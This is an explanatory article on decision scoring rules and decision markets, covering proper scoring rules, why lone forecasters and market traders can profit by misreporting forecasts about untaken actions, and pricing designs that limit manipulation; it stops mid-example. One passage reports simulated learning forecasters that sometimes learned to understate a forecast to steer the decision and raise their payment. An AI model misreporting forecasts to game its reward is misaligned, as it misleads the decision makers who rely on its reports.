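# Decision scoring rules and decision markets: paying for forecasts that determine which action is taken

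## Scoring rules, prediction markets and forecasts about several possible actions

Decision scoring rules and decision markets are ways of paying people for forecasts that a decision maker will use to choose between actions. For example, a project manager might have to hire one of two developers and want the one who is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager asks someone who knows both developers for the probability that each would finish on time if hired, and then hires one of them. Once the project is finished, the manager can check the forecast about the developer who was hired, but can never check the other forecast, because nobody will learn how the rejected developer would have done.

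The example comes from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, and the difficulty is how to pay for the forecasts. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to pay forecasters so that they earn the most by being honest. But those methods compare a forecast with its outcome, and here one of the two forecasts has no outcome.

### Paying for a single forecast

The problem is easier when the manager has already hired A and only wants to know the chance that A will finish on time. Weather services faced this kind of problem early. Border's *Convexity and incentive design* traces scoring rules to the evaluation of weather forecasters, and credits W. E. Cooke of Western Australia with first attaching rough probabilities to forecasts, in 1905.

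A scoring rule is a formula that takes the reported probability distribution p and the outcome ω that actually occurred, and returns a payment S(p, ω). The forecaster has to choose p before knowing ω. What they can maximise is the expected score, which weights the payment for each outcome by the probability q(ω) that they privately give it:

S(p, q) = Σ q(ω) S(p, ω)

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster with any belief q cannot get a higher expected score by reporting something other than q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee of $5 is proper, but such a fee gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

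The obvious formula fails. If the manager simply pays the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports x expects 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.4x. That keeps rising all the way to x = 1, so the best report is certainty. The quadratic score repairs this by charging for concentrated forecasts:

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σ p(ω′)²

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, including the ones that didn't happen. For the same forecaster, who believes that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time, it works out as follows.

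| Reported chance of "on time" | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A forecaster maximizes her expected quadratic score by reporting her true beliefs. The expected score equals Σ q(ω)² − Σ (p(ω) − q(ω))². Her report p doesn't affect the first term, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when p equals her belief q. Some scores are negative, but the manager could avoid negative payments by adding 1 to every score and paying $500 a point. These changes keep the rule strictly proper, as does multiplying by any positive number or adding any constant.

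The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, S(p, ω) = log p(ω). With natural logarithms, the same forecaster expects a score of −0.61 from honestly reporting 70%, −0.69 from reporting 50% and −0.76 from reporting 90%. So this rule penalises the overconfident report more than the underconfident one, whereas the quadratic rule penalised both equally. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score with its sign reversed is also the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

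### The convex function behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one theorem describes them all. Write G(q) for the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and honestly reports it. The theorem links strict properness to the shape of G, which has to be strictly convex: its graph curves upward, so that a straight line touching it at one point lies below it everywhere else. In the version usually quoted, from Gneiting and Raftery (2007), a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if some strictly convex G exists with

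S(p, ω) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′(p)(ω)

Here G′(p) is the slope of G at p, with one component for each outcome. Where G has a kink, G′(p) can be any slope that keeps the line below the graph.

Averaging the formula over the forecaster's belief q gives an expected score of G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p), which is the height at q of the line tangent to G at p. Choosing a report p therefore amounts to choosing a tangent line. The height at q reaches its maximum, G(q), only when the forecaster reports q.

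We can check this against the numbers in the table. For the quadratic score, G is the sum of the squared probabilities, so with two outcomes and a chance x of "on time", G is x² + (1 − x)². At x = 0.9, G is 0.82 and its slope is 1.6. The tangent there has height 0.82 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.50 at x = 0.7, which is the expected score of the forecaster who believed the chance was 70% and reported 90%.

Conversely, any proper rule makes an honest forecaster's expected score a convex function of the belief. For any fixed report, the expected score is linear in the belief. Under a proper rule, honest reporting always earns the highest of these expected scores, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. Border calls the proof "surprisingly easy", although McCarthy gave none when he published the result in 1956. Hendrickson and Buehler supplied a full proof in 1971, the same year Savage published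 his own account of such rules.

G measures how much an honest forecaster expects to earn from a given state of knowledge. Many common rules, including the quadratic and the logarithmic, are symmetric, meaning that relabelling the outcomes does not change the payments. Because G is convex, symmetry makes it lowest when all outcomes are equally likely, and it rises from there towards certainty. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects 1/m when m outcomes are equally likely and 1 when rightly certain of a single outcome.

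*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) says that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the underlying distribution is more extreme. This can be false when the rule isn't symmetric. Suppose the manager adds a bonus of 2 to the quadratic score whenever the project is late. The rule remains strictly proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. But an honest forecaster who is certain of "on time" now expects a score of 1, while one who thinks both outcomes equally likely expects 1.5. For every strictly proper rule, G is highest at a forecast that is certain of some outcome, though not necessarily at every such forecast.

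A weather forecaster is not tempted to choose a report that makes the outcome easier to predict, because no report has that effect on tomorrow's weather. The classical theory of scoring rules depends on this lack of influence. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer place the papers of McCarthy, Brier, Good and Savage in a line of work on events that whoever asks for the forecast cannot influence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the matching assumption about the forecaster, that the prediction itself does not influence the event.

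### From one forecaster to a market

A manager with several informed acquaintances could pay each of them a separate score, but would pay many times over for the same information. In the early 2000s the economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule, which pays only for improvements. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast. Once the outcome is known, each person who did so receives the score of their new forecast and pays the score of the one they replaced.

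Suppose the manager has hired A and opens the market at a 50% chance of "on time", using the quadratic score. One trader moves the forecast to 60%, a second moves it to 70%, and the market closes. The opening forecast scores 0.50 either way. The 60% forecast scores 0.68 if A is on time and 0.28 if A is late, and the 70% forecast scores 0.82 or 0.02. If A is on time, the first trader gains 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 and the second gains 0.82 − 0.68 = 0.14. If A is late, the first loses 0.22 and the second loses 0.26.

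A second trader who believes 70% expects 0.7 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.02 from the trade. Leaving the forecast at 60% would earn nothing, and no other report has a higher expected payment. The second trader can't change the previous forecast's score, so subtracting it doesn't affect which report is best, and a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper for each trade taken alone. This property, called myopic incentive compatibility, means that honesty maximises a trader's expected payment for the current report, leaving later trades aside. But a trader who expects to come back can push the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and profit by correcting them.

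Most of the payments cancel, because the first trader receives the score of the 60% forecast and the second trader pays it. The sponsor therefore pays the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, which is 0.32 here if A is on time. However many people trade, the most the sponsor can pay is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, which happens when the final forecast is certain and correct.

*Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) explains that traders in such a market don't need to see a scoring formula, because an automated market maker can run the same mechanism by selling contracts that pay $1 if a given outcome happens. With the logarithmic score and two outcomes, let s and t be the numbers of "on time" and "late" contracts that traders hold. The market maker sets its charges so that traders have paid a total of log(eˢ + eᵗ), apart from a constant. The current price of an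 "on time" contract is then eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ), which is also the market's forecast probability that A finishes on time. Starting from zero contracts and a price of 50 cents, a trader who wants to raise the price to 60 cents buys 0.405 contracts for about 22 cents. If A finishes on time, the trader gains 18 cents, which matches log 0.6 − log 0.5. If A is late, the trader loses the 22 cents, which matches log 0.4 − log 0.5.

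### A forecast for each action

Now put the manager back at the point where neither developer has the job. A single distribution over "on time" and "late" no longer covers what the manager needs to know. The forecaster has to supply a conditional forecast, a distribution over outcomes given that the manager takes a particular action, for every action available. Chen and colleagues set these out as a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. Someone who gives A a 70% chance and B an 80% chance would report this one:

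| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hire A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hire B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1, but the columns need not, because the rows describe separate possible futures, only one of which will happen.

To choose whom to hire, the manager then needs a decision rule, which is a function that takes the reported table and returns an action or a probability of taking each action. The most natural is the max rule, which always takes the action with the best reported forecast. On the table above, it hires B. With more than two outcomes (on time, a month late, never), the manager would first have to assign a value to each, and the rule would then take the action with the highest expected value. Other rules choose at random, for instance by hiring the developer with the better forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

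A lone forecaster knows that the manager will apply the decision rule to the table they submit. A trader in a market has less control over the decision, because the rule is applied to the final table, which later traders may have changed. The trader's own payment, however, depends on the table as they left it.

Hanson introduced decision markets in 1999. He proposed opening one conditional market per action and cancelling all trades in the markets for actions that the decision maker doesn't take. In the hiring case, there would be a market on whether A finishes on time, valid only if the manager hires A, and a matching one for B. Suppose a trader pays 65 cents for a contract in A's market. If A is hired and finishes on time, the contract pays $1. If A is hired and finishes late, it pays nothing. If B is hired, the trader gets the 65 cents back and breaks even. The contract is therefore worth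 buying exactly when the trader thinks that A, if hired, has more than a 65% chance of finishing on time. The chance that the manager hires A doesn't matter, at least for a trader too small to affect it. The price should therefore settle near the probability that A finishes on time if hired, which is what the manager wants to know.

The scheme works equally well with market scoring rules. Traders revise whichever rows of the table they know something about, and the sponsor scores only the row for the action taken. A trader who has worked with B but never met A can trade on B alone. Hanson's later chapter *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* applies the idea to government, where markets would estimate the consequences of a policy officials are still considering. Chen and colleagues call the 1999 scheme "a natural proposal", but cancelling trades on the actions not taken creates bad incentives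 for anyone whose report can influence the decision.

### What the theory assumes about forecasters

The basic models assume that forecasters are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their expected payment and not its spread. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can report 50% and receive 0.50 for certain, or report 70% and receive either 0.82 or 0.02, with an expected payment of 0.58. A cautious forecaster might well move the report towards 50%. If the manager knew exactly how cautious the forecaster was, a suitable rescaling of the payments would restore the incentive to report honestly, but managers seldom know this.

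Chen and colleagues also assume that forecasters have already formed their beliefs, and that they know both the scoring formula and the decision rule before they report. They leave out the effort and expense of gathering information.

The remaining assumption is that forecasters have no stake in the action beyond their payment. The model excludes a friend of A's who talks A up, and a trader who could sabotage the project after betting on a delay. Boutilier (2012) worked out how to compensate an expert who prefers some of the decision maker's actions to others, and Shi and colleagues (2009) studied markets whose traders can influence the outcome. Without such motives, a forecaster can prefer one developer to another only because of the payment formula.

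## Why a single forecaster gains by misreporting

As far as Oesterheld and Conitzer are aware, Othman and Sandholm were the first to point out the bad incentives, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Their model has one forecaster, two possible outcomes and a deterministic decision rule, meaning one that never chooses an action at random. Chen and Kash extended the model to any number of outcomes and to random decision rules in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011).

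### No score makes honesty about every action strictly best

Othman and Sandholm proved that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper scoring rule. To see why, suppose the manager uses the max rule, and compare two tables. Both give B an 80% chance of finishing on time, but table P gives A a 70% chance and table Q gives A a 60% chance. The manager hires B on either table.

Write V(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who believes P and reports Q. A strictly proper score would have to satisfy both of these inequalities:

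V(P, P) > V(P, Q)

V(Q, Q) > V(Q, P)

But reporting Q causes the manager to hire B, and P and Q agree about B, so the expected score from reporting Q is the same whether the forecaster believes P or Q. This means V(P, Q) = V(Q, Q). By the same reasoning, V(Q, P) = V(P, P). Substituting these into the inequalities gives V(P, P) > V(Q, Q) and V(Q, Q) > V(P, P), which contradict each other.

The argument holds for any score, even one whose formula depends on which developer the manager hires and on the forecast about the other one. It requires only two tables that lead to the same action and contain the same forecast for that action but differ elsewhere. Every deterministic rule has such a pair. Suppose a rule for two developers had none, and consider three possible forecasts about each developer, which make nine tables. Each forecast about A could then appear in at most one table that leads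 the manager to hire A, so at most three tables lead to A. Likewise, at most three lead to B. The manager would then hire nobody on at least three tables, which the rule doesn't allow.

The result also follows from the convex function G from the previous section. G is now the honest expected score as a function of the whole table, and Chen and Kash show that strict properness still requires it to be strictly convex. G would therefore have to curve in every direction, including the one in which only the forecast about the rejected developer changes. But G has to stay flat in that direction because, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out, the manager makes only one decision and can sample only one of the conditional distributions. Chen and Kash use the same reasoning to rule out many random rules that give some actions no chance. A rule that gives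 every action some chance avoids this problem.

### A lie that pays

The proof shows only that a forecaster can tell some lies without losing money. A forecaster who believes table P and reports table Q understates A's chances by ten points, and the manager still hires B. A forecaster with a grudge against A could report 0% and lose nothing. Such lies matter if the manager wants to know how close A came or might need a second developer later, but they don't lead to a worse hire.

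Othman and Sandholm's example shows a more serious fault: the forecaster can raise their pay by lying about the rejected action. Suppose A has a 50% chance of finishing on time and B has a 25% chance. The manager uses the max rule and pays a logarithmic score for the forecast about whoever gets the job. With the score 1 + log₁₀ p(ω), an accurate forecast has an expected score of about 0.70 if A gets the job and 0.756 if B does, which match Othman and Sandholm's figures. The table also gives the expected quadratic score.

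| Report about A | Report about B | Manager hires | Expected log score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 0.699 | 0.500 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 0.756 | 0.625 |

If the forecaster is honest, the manager hires A and the score is 0.699 whether or not A finishes on time. If she reports 20% for A, the manager hires B, and she receives 0.398 if B is on time and 0.875 if B is late. Since B has a 75% chance of being late, her expected score is 0.756. Any report about A below 25% works equally well. By misreporting, the forecaster gains 0.057 points on average, and the manager's chance of getting the project on time falls from 50% to 25%.

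Checking the forecaster's record wouldn't expose her. Over many such projects, the developers in B's position would finish about a quarter of them on time, as she had forecast. Her false forecasts are all about developers the manager didn't hire.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, rework this example and name the two kinds of accuracy separately. They call a score observationally strictly proper if every report that maximises it is correct about the actions that can occur given that report. The score in the example meets this definition because the forecaster's best report is right about B. They call a score counterfactually proper if honest reporting about the actions that can't occur is among the forecaster's best options. The score in the example doesn't meet this definition because she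 does better by lying about A. A score could meet both definitions and still leave her indifferent about what she reports for A, and the impossibility proof shows that the manager can't do better than this under a deterministic rule.

### A preference for predictable actions

The forecaster gains by lying because B's result is easier to predict. Suppose the manager scores the forecast for whichever action they take with an ordinary strictly proper score. If the forecaster wants the manager to take a particular action, her best forecast for that action is her true belief, and her expected score is G of that action's outcome distribution. Under the max rule, she can bring about any action that has some chance of success by forecasting it honestly and reporting lower chances for all the others. She therefore prefers the action with the highest G, even when the manager would prefer another with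 a higher chance of success.

With two outcomes and a symmetric score, G depends only on how far the chance of success is from 50%. The forecaster then prefers the worse of two developers exactly when their chances add up to less than 100%, which is always true if both are below 50%. With A at 70% and B at 80%, she and the manager both want B. With A at 70% and B at 20%, the manager wants A, but the forecaster prefers B because her expected quadratic score is 0.68 if B is chosen and 0.58 if A is.

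The harm to the manager can be far larger than the forecaster's gain. Suppose A has a 98% chance of finishing on time and B has a 1% chance. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster expects to score 0.9608 if the manager chooses A and 0.9802 if the manager chooses B. At $500 a point, she gains about $10 by persuading the manager to choose B, which will almost certainly finish late.

Boeken and colleagues describe this preference as one for low entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and their general definition of it is G with its sign reversed. For their version of the quadratic score, the entropy of an event with probability p is its variance, p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. In their example, a forecaster finds traffic hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. By announcing a terrible jam on Route A, the forecaster can send all the cars to Route B and get a good score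 for an accurate forecast there, while nobody learns whether Route A would have jammed.

Only a symmetric score makes the forecaster favour developers purely for being predictable. The bonus of 2 for a late project was harmless when the manager had already hired A. Once the forecaster's report can change who gets the job, the bonus gives her a reason to favour developers who will probably be late.

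The conflict can be starker when there are many outcomes. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecaster's expected quadratic score is 1/m for the best action and 1 for the other. For instance, if the manager cares about revenue, A's product might be equally likely to earn any of ten amounts between $100,000 and $1 million, while B's product is certain to earn nothing. The forecaster then expects a score of 0.1 if the manager hires A and 1 if the manager hires B. Under the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, she expects −2.30 from A and 0 from B, and this gap grows without limit as m increases.

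In the revenue example, the conflict also depends on how much detail the manager asks for. If the manager asked only whether the product would earn anything, both forecasts would be certain and the forecaster would have no reason to prefer B. Asking for the exact amount makes A's result harder to predict, which gives her a reason to steer the manager away from A, the valuable product.

### Settling for honesty about the chosen action

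Since full strict properness can't be achieved, Othman and Sandholm proposed a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness. A score is quasi-strictly proper for a decision rule if the forecaster can never gain by lying, and earns strictly less than she would by being honest if her report is wrong about any action it might lead the manager to take. She can still misreport the other actions without penalty, as long as this doesn't change the manager's choice.

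This is Chen and Kash's wording of the definition, which corrects how Othman and Sandholm's original treats ties. Suppose both developers have a 50% chance and the forecaster reports 40% for A and 50% for B. The manager hires B, and the forecaster's expected score is the same as if she had reported both chances honestly. The manager still gets an equally good developer, so the corrected definition allows this misreport, which the original counts as a violation.

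For the max rule with two outcomes, quasi-strict properness requires the honest expected score to rise with the chance of success. We write h(x) for an honest forecaster's expected score when the manager takes an action whose chance of success is x. We can leave the forecasts about other actions out of h. Repeating the argument about tables P and Q with "at least as large" in place of "larger" shows that an honest forecaster must have the same expected score on both.

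Suppose that A's chance is a and B's is a smaller b. An honest forecaster gets A hired and expects h(a). She could instead forecast B honestly and report a chance below b for A, which gets B hired, and then she expects h(b). She gains nothing by lying only if h(a) is at least h(b). This must hold for every such a and b, so h can never fall as the chance of success rises. Strict honesty about the chosen action also makes h strictly convex, which rules out flat stretches, so h must always rise with the chance of success.

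No symmetric score can meet this requirement, because an honest forecaster then expects the same score from an action with a 75% chance of success as from one with a 25% chance, so h(0.75) = h(0.25). This rules out the quadratic and logarithmic scores. An asymmetric score can meet the requirement if it rewards success enough, in effect by giving the forecaster a share of the result. The impossibility applies only to a lone forecaster. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that a symmetric score can work when the decision maker evaluates two or more forecasters jointly.

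### Which decision rules allow it

The score also has to suit the decision rule. Othman and Sandholm concluded that a quasi-strictly proper score requires a rule that switches between actions only where their reported probabilities are equal. Suppose instead that the manager favors A and hires B only if B's reported chance is more than ten percentage points higher. This rule switches at unequal probabilities, such as 50% for A and 60% for B.

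At a switching point, the two developers must be worth the same to the forecaster. If B were worth more, a forecaster whose beliefs lay just on A's side would change her report by a fraction of a point to get B hired. With a continuous score, such a small misstatement would barely lower her expected score. If A were worth more, a forecaster just on B's side would misreport to get A hired. So h(0.5) must equal h(0.6). The manager also switches when A is at 60% and B is at 70%, so h(0.6) must equal h(0.7). But a strictly convex function can't take the same value at three points, so no continuous score is quasi-strictly proper for this rule.

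That argument assumes the manager uses the same formula to pay for forecasts about A and about B. Chen and Kash let the formula depend on the action. Their construction can then accommodate the manager's preference for A by paying as much for an honest forecast of 50% for A as for an honest forecast of 60% for B.

Their general recipe works for any manager who takes the action with the highest value of some strictly convex function of its forecast. The manager sets the payments so that the forecaster's G is that same function, which makes both rank the actions identically. The recipe also covers what Chen and Kash call "strange rules", such as taking the action whose probability is farthest from 50%. The ordinary quadratic score works for that rule because the manager and the forecaster both prefer the most predictable developer. The manager's choice under this rule can switch from one developer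 to the other at unequal probabilities, such as 20% and 80%, so Othman and Sandholm's condition is too strong in general. It holds when one formula applies to every action and the forecaster's expected score from honest reporting rises with the chance of success.

Chen and Kash wrongly say that one of their scores is quasi-strictly proper for a manager who maximises expected value over more than two outcomes. That score uses the forecast only to calculate an expected value. Suppose the forecaster is sure that A's product will earn $100,000, but reports even chances of nothing and $200,000. Her expected score is unchanged because the expected value is the same, even though she has misdescribed the developer the manager hires. The score is therefore not quasi-strictly proper by Chen and Kash's own definition, although it gives her no reason to steer the manager to a worse developer.

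Depending on how people react to forecasts, a forecaster can even profit by lying about the action people end up taking. Boeken and colleagues consider cases in which any nearly correct report leads people to take an action whose outcome is hard to predict, while a sufficiently wrong report leads them to one whose outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster may then have to misstate the chances of the second action's outcomes to get people to choose it. They prove that, apart from constant payments and similar degenerate cases, no ordinary score is proper for every way choices might respond to forecasts. This holds even if every action always has some chance of being taken, as long as the score ignores those chances.

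### Whether a learning forecaster finds the lie

These results describe what a forecaster would gain by lying, but not whether a real one would discover it. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested this with simulated forecasters that learned by trial and error. Each round had two urns, each either good or bad. Two-thirds of the balls in a good urn were red, compared with one-third in a bad urn. The forecaster received a starting probability that each urn was good, drew one ball from one of the urns, and reported new probabilities. A simulated decision maker then opened the urn with the higher reported probability. The forecaster's payment was the logarithmic score of its report about that urn, minus the score of the starting probability.

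In most runs the program learned to report accurately, although it could have earned more by misreporting. In others, after drawing a red ball from one urn, it learned to give an accurate forecast for that urn and too low a forecast for the other. The incentive differs slightly from that in the 50% and 25% example, because this payment rewards improvement on the starting probability. The program could expect to improve only the forecast for the urn it had sampled, so it gained by getting the decision maker to open that urn.

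The same lie would have been profitable after a blue ball, but the program never learned it in Wang and Pfeiffer's runs. A blue ball makes the sampled urn look worse, so the program would have had to understate its forecast for the other urn by much more to change the choice. If it understates by too little, the decision maker still opens the other urn, and the program earns less than it would have with an honest forecast. Training adjusted the program's behaviour in small steps, which made it hard to find a lie that is profitable only when it is large. The honest runs are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster better at searching for profitable reports would also be honest.

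## How traders can manipulate a market that picks the best-looking action

A lone forecaster under a symmetric score steers the decision maker towards whichever action is easiest to predict. In a market, each trader is paid only for improving the forecast, so she earns nothing from a predictable action that the market already forecasts correctly. She profits most from correcting the price that is most wrong, but she is paid only if the decision maker takes the corresponding action.

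Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, and a trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she corrects only A's price, the manager hires B and cancels the trades on A, so she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and she expects to gain 0.02 under the quadratic score. B's price already matched her belief, so she could expect to profit only if the manager hired A.

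Under the quadratic score, a trader who replaces the market's forecast p for an action with her belief q expects to gain Σ (q(ω) − p(ω))² if the decision maker takes that action. For any other strictly proper score, her expected gain is the gap at q between the score's convex function G and its tangent at p. Either way, she ranks the actions by how far the market's forecasts were from her beliefs, regardless of how good the actions are.

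In another example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The last trader thinks the market is far too optimistic about solar and exactly right about wind.

| | Market's chance of profit | Trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If she is honest, she lowers the forecast for solar to 1/3 and the company invests in wind. This saves the company from the worse investment, but her payment is 0 because she didn't improve the forecast for wind. If she also reports that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar. If solar then loses money, her forecast scores 7/9 and the old one 1/9, so she gains 2/3. If solar makes a profit, she loses 2/3. She thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so she expects to gain 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Her false report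 lowers the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

### Talking up the second-best action

The next example, based on one from Othman and Sandholm, works in the other direction. Developer A has an 80% chance of finishing on time and B has a 75% chance. The market correctly prices A's contract, which pays $1 if A finishes on time, at 80 cents, but it prices B's at only 20 cents. A trader who knows the true chances would like to buy B's contracts, but they count only if the manager hires B, so she keeps buying until B's price is just above 80 cents.

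With linear pricing, the price rises by one cent for every hundredth of a contract bought. (This is the quadratic score on a smaller scale.) Moving B's price from 20 to 80 cents takes 0.6 contracts at an average price of 50 cents, so she pays 30 cents. Each contract is worth 75 cents, so her purchase is worth 45 cents and her profit is 15 cents. She gains 15.1 cents on what she bought below 75 cents and loses 0.1 cents on what she bought between 75 and 80 cents.

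A sponsor can't discourage the manipulator by making prices harder to move. If moving a price by one cent took a hundred times as many contracts, she would need a hundred times as much money, but her expected profit would also be a hundred times larger. The change would stop only traders who couldn't raise the money.

Chen and Kash call the manipulation "safe". If later trades put A back on top, the manager hires A and the trader gets her money back. If B stays on top, she expects a profit.

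Later traders also have little reason to correct B's price. Suppose the next trader knows the true chances and moves B back to 75 cents. The manager then hires A and cancels that trade, so the trader earns nothing, the same as by not trading. B's false price can therefore survive even when every later trader knows it is false, and Chen and Kash conclude that the market may get stuck there. An ordinary prediction market offers better protection because traders can profit by correcting a false price. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), later trades partly undo an outsider's manipulation. The false price lasts longer if traders treat it as information, and it doesn't revert at all if they adopt it as their own belief.

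The trader could instead have sold A's contracts until their price fell below 75 cents, as in the solar and wind example, and moved B to exactly 75. She would then earn the whole 0.151 without the small loss. This strategy is better if she is certain to trade last. Otherwise, a later trader can buy A's contracts cheaply and raise A's price above B's again, so that A is chosen and its contracts count. The manipulator then has to pay out on contracts that she sold for too little.

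In the energy market, a trader who has reported that wind has no chance loses 0.32 on average if somebody restores wind to 2/5, which is more than the 2/9 (about 0.222) she hoped to gain. She would do better to leave wind alone and lower solar to just above 2/5 instead of all the way to 1/3. Solar is still chosen, she gives up only about 0.009 of the 0.222, and a later trader gains nothing by moving solar the rest of the way.

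Chen and Kash's stuck price has one weak point. The last trader in the hiring market can make about 0.001 by lowering B's price to 75 cents and A's to just below that, which still gets B hired. This would be a bad idea if anyone might trade afterwards, because a later trader could profit by raising A's price again.

### Why no pricing rule prevents it

Othman and Sandholm proved that every market scoring rule combined with the max rule is open to this kind of manipulation. Suppose the market prices A correctly and B too low. A trader who pushes B's price up to A's pays A's price only for the last contract and less for all the others, so her average price is below A's chance of success. If B's true chance lies between that average and A's chance, B is the worse developer, but her contracts are worth more than she paid. She would have earned nothing by trading honestly. Every pricing rule leaves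 this gap between the average price and the last one, so every pricing rule has cases in which the manipulation is profitable.

The quasi-strictly proper scores from the previous section don't prevent this manipulation, although they make a lone forecaster honest about the action taken. One of them pays 2x − x² if the project is on time and −x² if it is late, where x is the reported chance that whoever gets the job will finish on time. In the 80% and 75% example, an honest trader expects to receive 0.64 for her forecast about A and to pay the same 0.64 for the forecast before it. If she falsely raises the forecast for B to 80%, she expects to receive only 0.56 but to pay only 0.26, because the earlier forecast about B was so inaccurate. The lie lowers her own expected score by 0.08 and the expected score she has to pay by 0.38. In an ordinary market, she couldn't change the score she has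 to pay.

Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility to every decision rule that can give an action zero probability of being chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research agenda for markets that would reward people for revealing their reasoning, cites Othman and Sandholm's manipulation as an example of why using such markets to make real decisions "generally appears to be a hard problem".

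### Limiting the damage

Othman and Sandholm responded, according to Chen and Kash, by looking for scores that reduce the incentive to manipulate without removing it. A trader profits from pushing up B's price only if B's true chance is higher than the average price of the contracts bought along the way. The sponsor therefore wants that average to be as close as possible to the final price, so that traders can profit this way only when B is nearly as good a developer as A.

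The logarithmic market maker is the worst choice here because it sells many contracts at very low prices. Suppose A is correctly priced at 80 cents, and B has a 30% chance but is priced at 1 cent. Raising B's price to 80 cents takes 5.98 contracts and costs $1.60, an average of 27 cents each. The contracts are worth 30 cents each, so the trader gains about 20 cents by getting the worse developer hired.

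As B's opening price falls, the number of contracts she can buy on the way to 80 cents grows without limit, but their total cost never exceeds $1.61. Her average price can therefore be arbitrarily low, and there is no limit to how much worse than A the hired developer can be. But pushing a developer with a 10% chance above one with an 80% chance is profitable only if the opening price is below about four ten-millionths of a dollar.

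Linear pricing already does better. Starting from zero, the average price is half the final price, so B must be at least half as good as A for the lie to pay. Two families of pricing rules improve on this by selling more contracts per cent of price movement as the price rises:

- If the number of contracts per cent is proportional to pᵏ at price p, the average price is at least (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the final price. Linear pricing is the case k = 0. With k = 8, B must have at least 90% of A's chance of success.
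- If the number is proportional to e^(λp), the average price is within 1/λ of the final price. With λ = 20, B's chance can't be more than five percentage points below A's.

The sponsor can make either guarantee as tight as it likes, but doing so makes low prices easier to move. With k = 8, moving a price by one cent takes about 1/65,000 as many contracts at 20 cents as at 80 cents. Traders then earn almost nothing for accurate forecasts about weak-looking actions, and a careless trade can move those prices a long way.

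The guarantees also cover only the case in which A's price is right and B starts out too cheap. They don't cover a last trader who pushes A's price down, or a market in which a bad developer already has the highest price. Suppose B has a 10% chance but trades at 90 cents, with A correctly priced at 80. Under linear pricing, the last trader can earn 7.5 cents by lowering B to just above 80, and the manager still hires B. Lowering B to 10 cents would get A hired but earn the trader nothing. The last trader has the same incentive under every pricing rule.

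Chen and Kash suggest that the sponsor spend more money instead. Once an hour or once a day, the sponsor could pick a trader at random and pay the full score of her forecast, without subtracting the score of the previous one. With a score that suits the max rule, she would have a reason to correct a price that everyone else leaves alone. Each offer adds to the sponsor's possible loss, so making it to every trader would be expensive.

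### Designs that avoid cancelled trades

Since cancelled trades cause much of the trouble, a sponsor might try contracts that always settle. One design has traders bet on the action and the outcome together. In the hiring case there would be four contracts, each paying $1 if its combination occurs:

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Manager hires A | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Manager hires B | 0.075 | 0.025 |

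The manager calculates the conditional forecasts from the prices. A's prices total 0.90, of which 0.72 is for "on time", so A's chance of being on time is 0.72/0.90, or 80%. The same calculation gives 75% for B.

Suppose both figures are correct and the market uses the logarithmic score. The last trader can raise the two prices for B almost tenfold, to about 0.75 and 0.25, and cut the prices for A to nearly zero, keeping A's "on time" price below three-quarters of A's remaining total. The manager then hires B. Whether B is on time or late, the price of the contract that pays out has risen nearly tenfold, so the trader gains about log 10, or 2.30, with no risk. She could have gained only 0.11 by confirming that the manager will hire A. She doesn't need to know anything about either developer. The less the other traders expect an action, the more she earns by causing it, so this design is worse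 than the one it replaces.

In the other design, traders bet only on whether the project will finish on time, whichever developer gets the job. Suppose everyone knows that one developer has an 80% chance of finishing on time and the other has a 20% chance, but only the traders know which is which. The manager opens the market at 80 cents, planning to hire developer A but switch to developer B at any sign of bad news.

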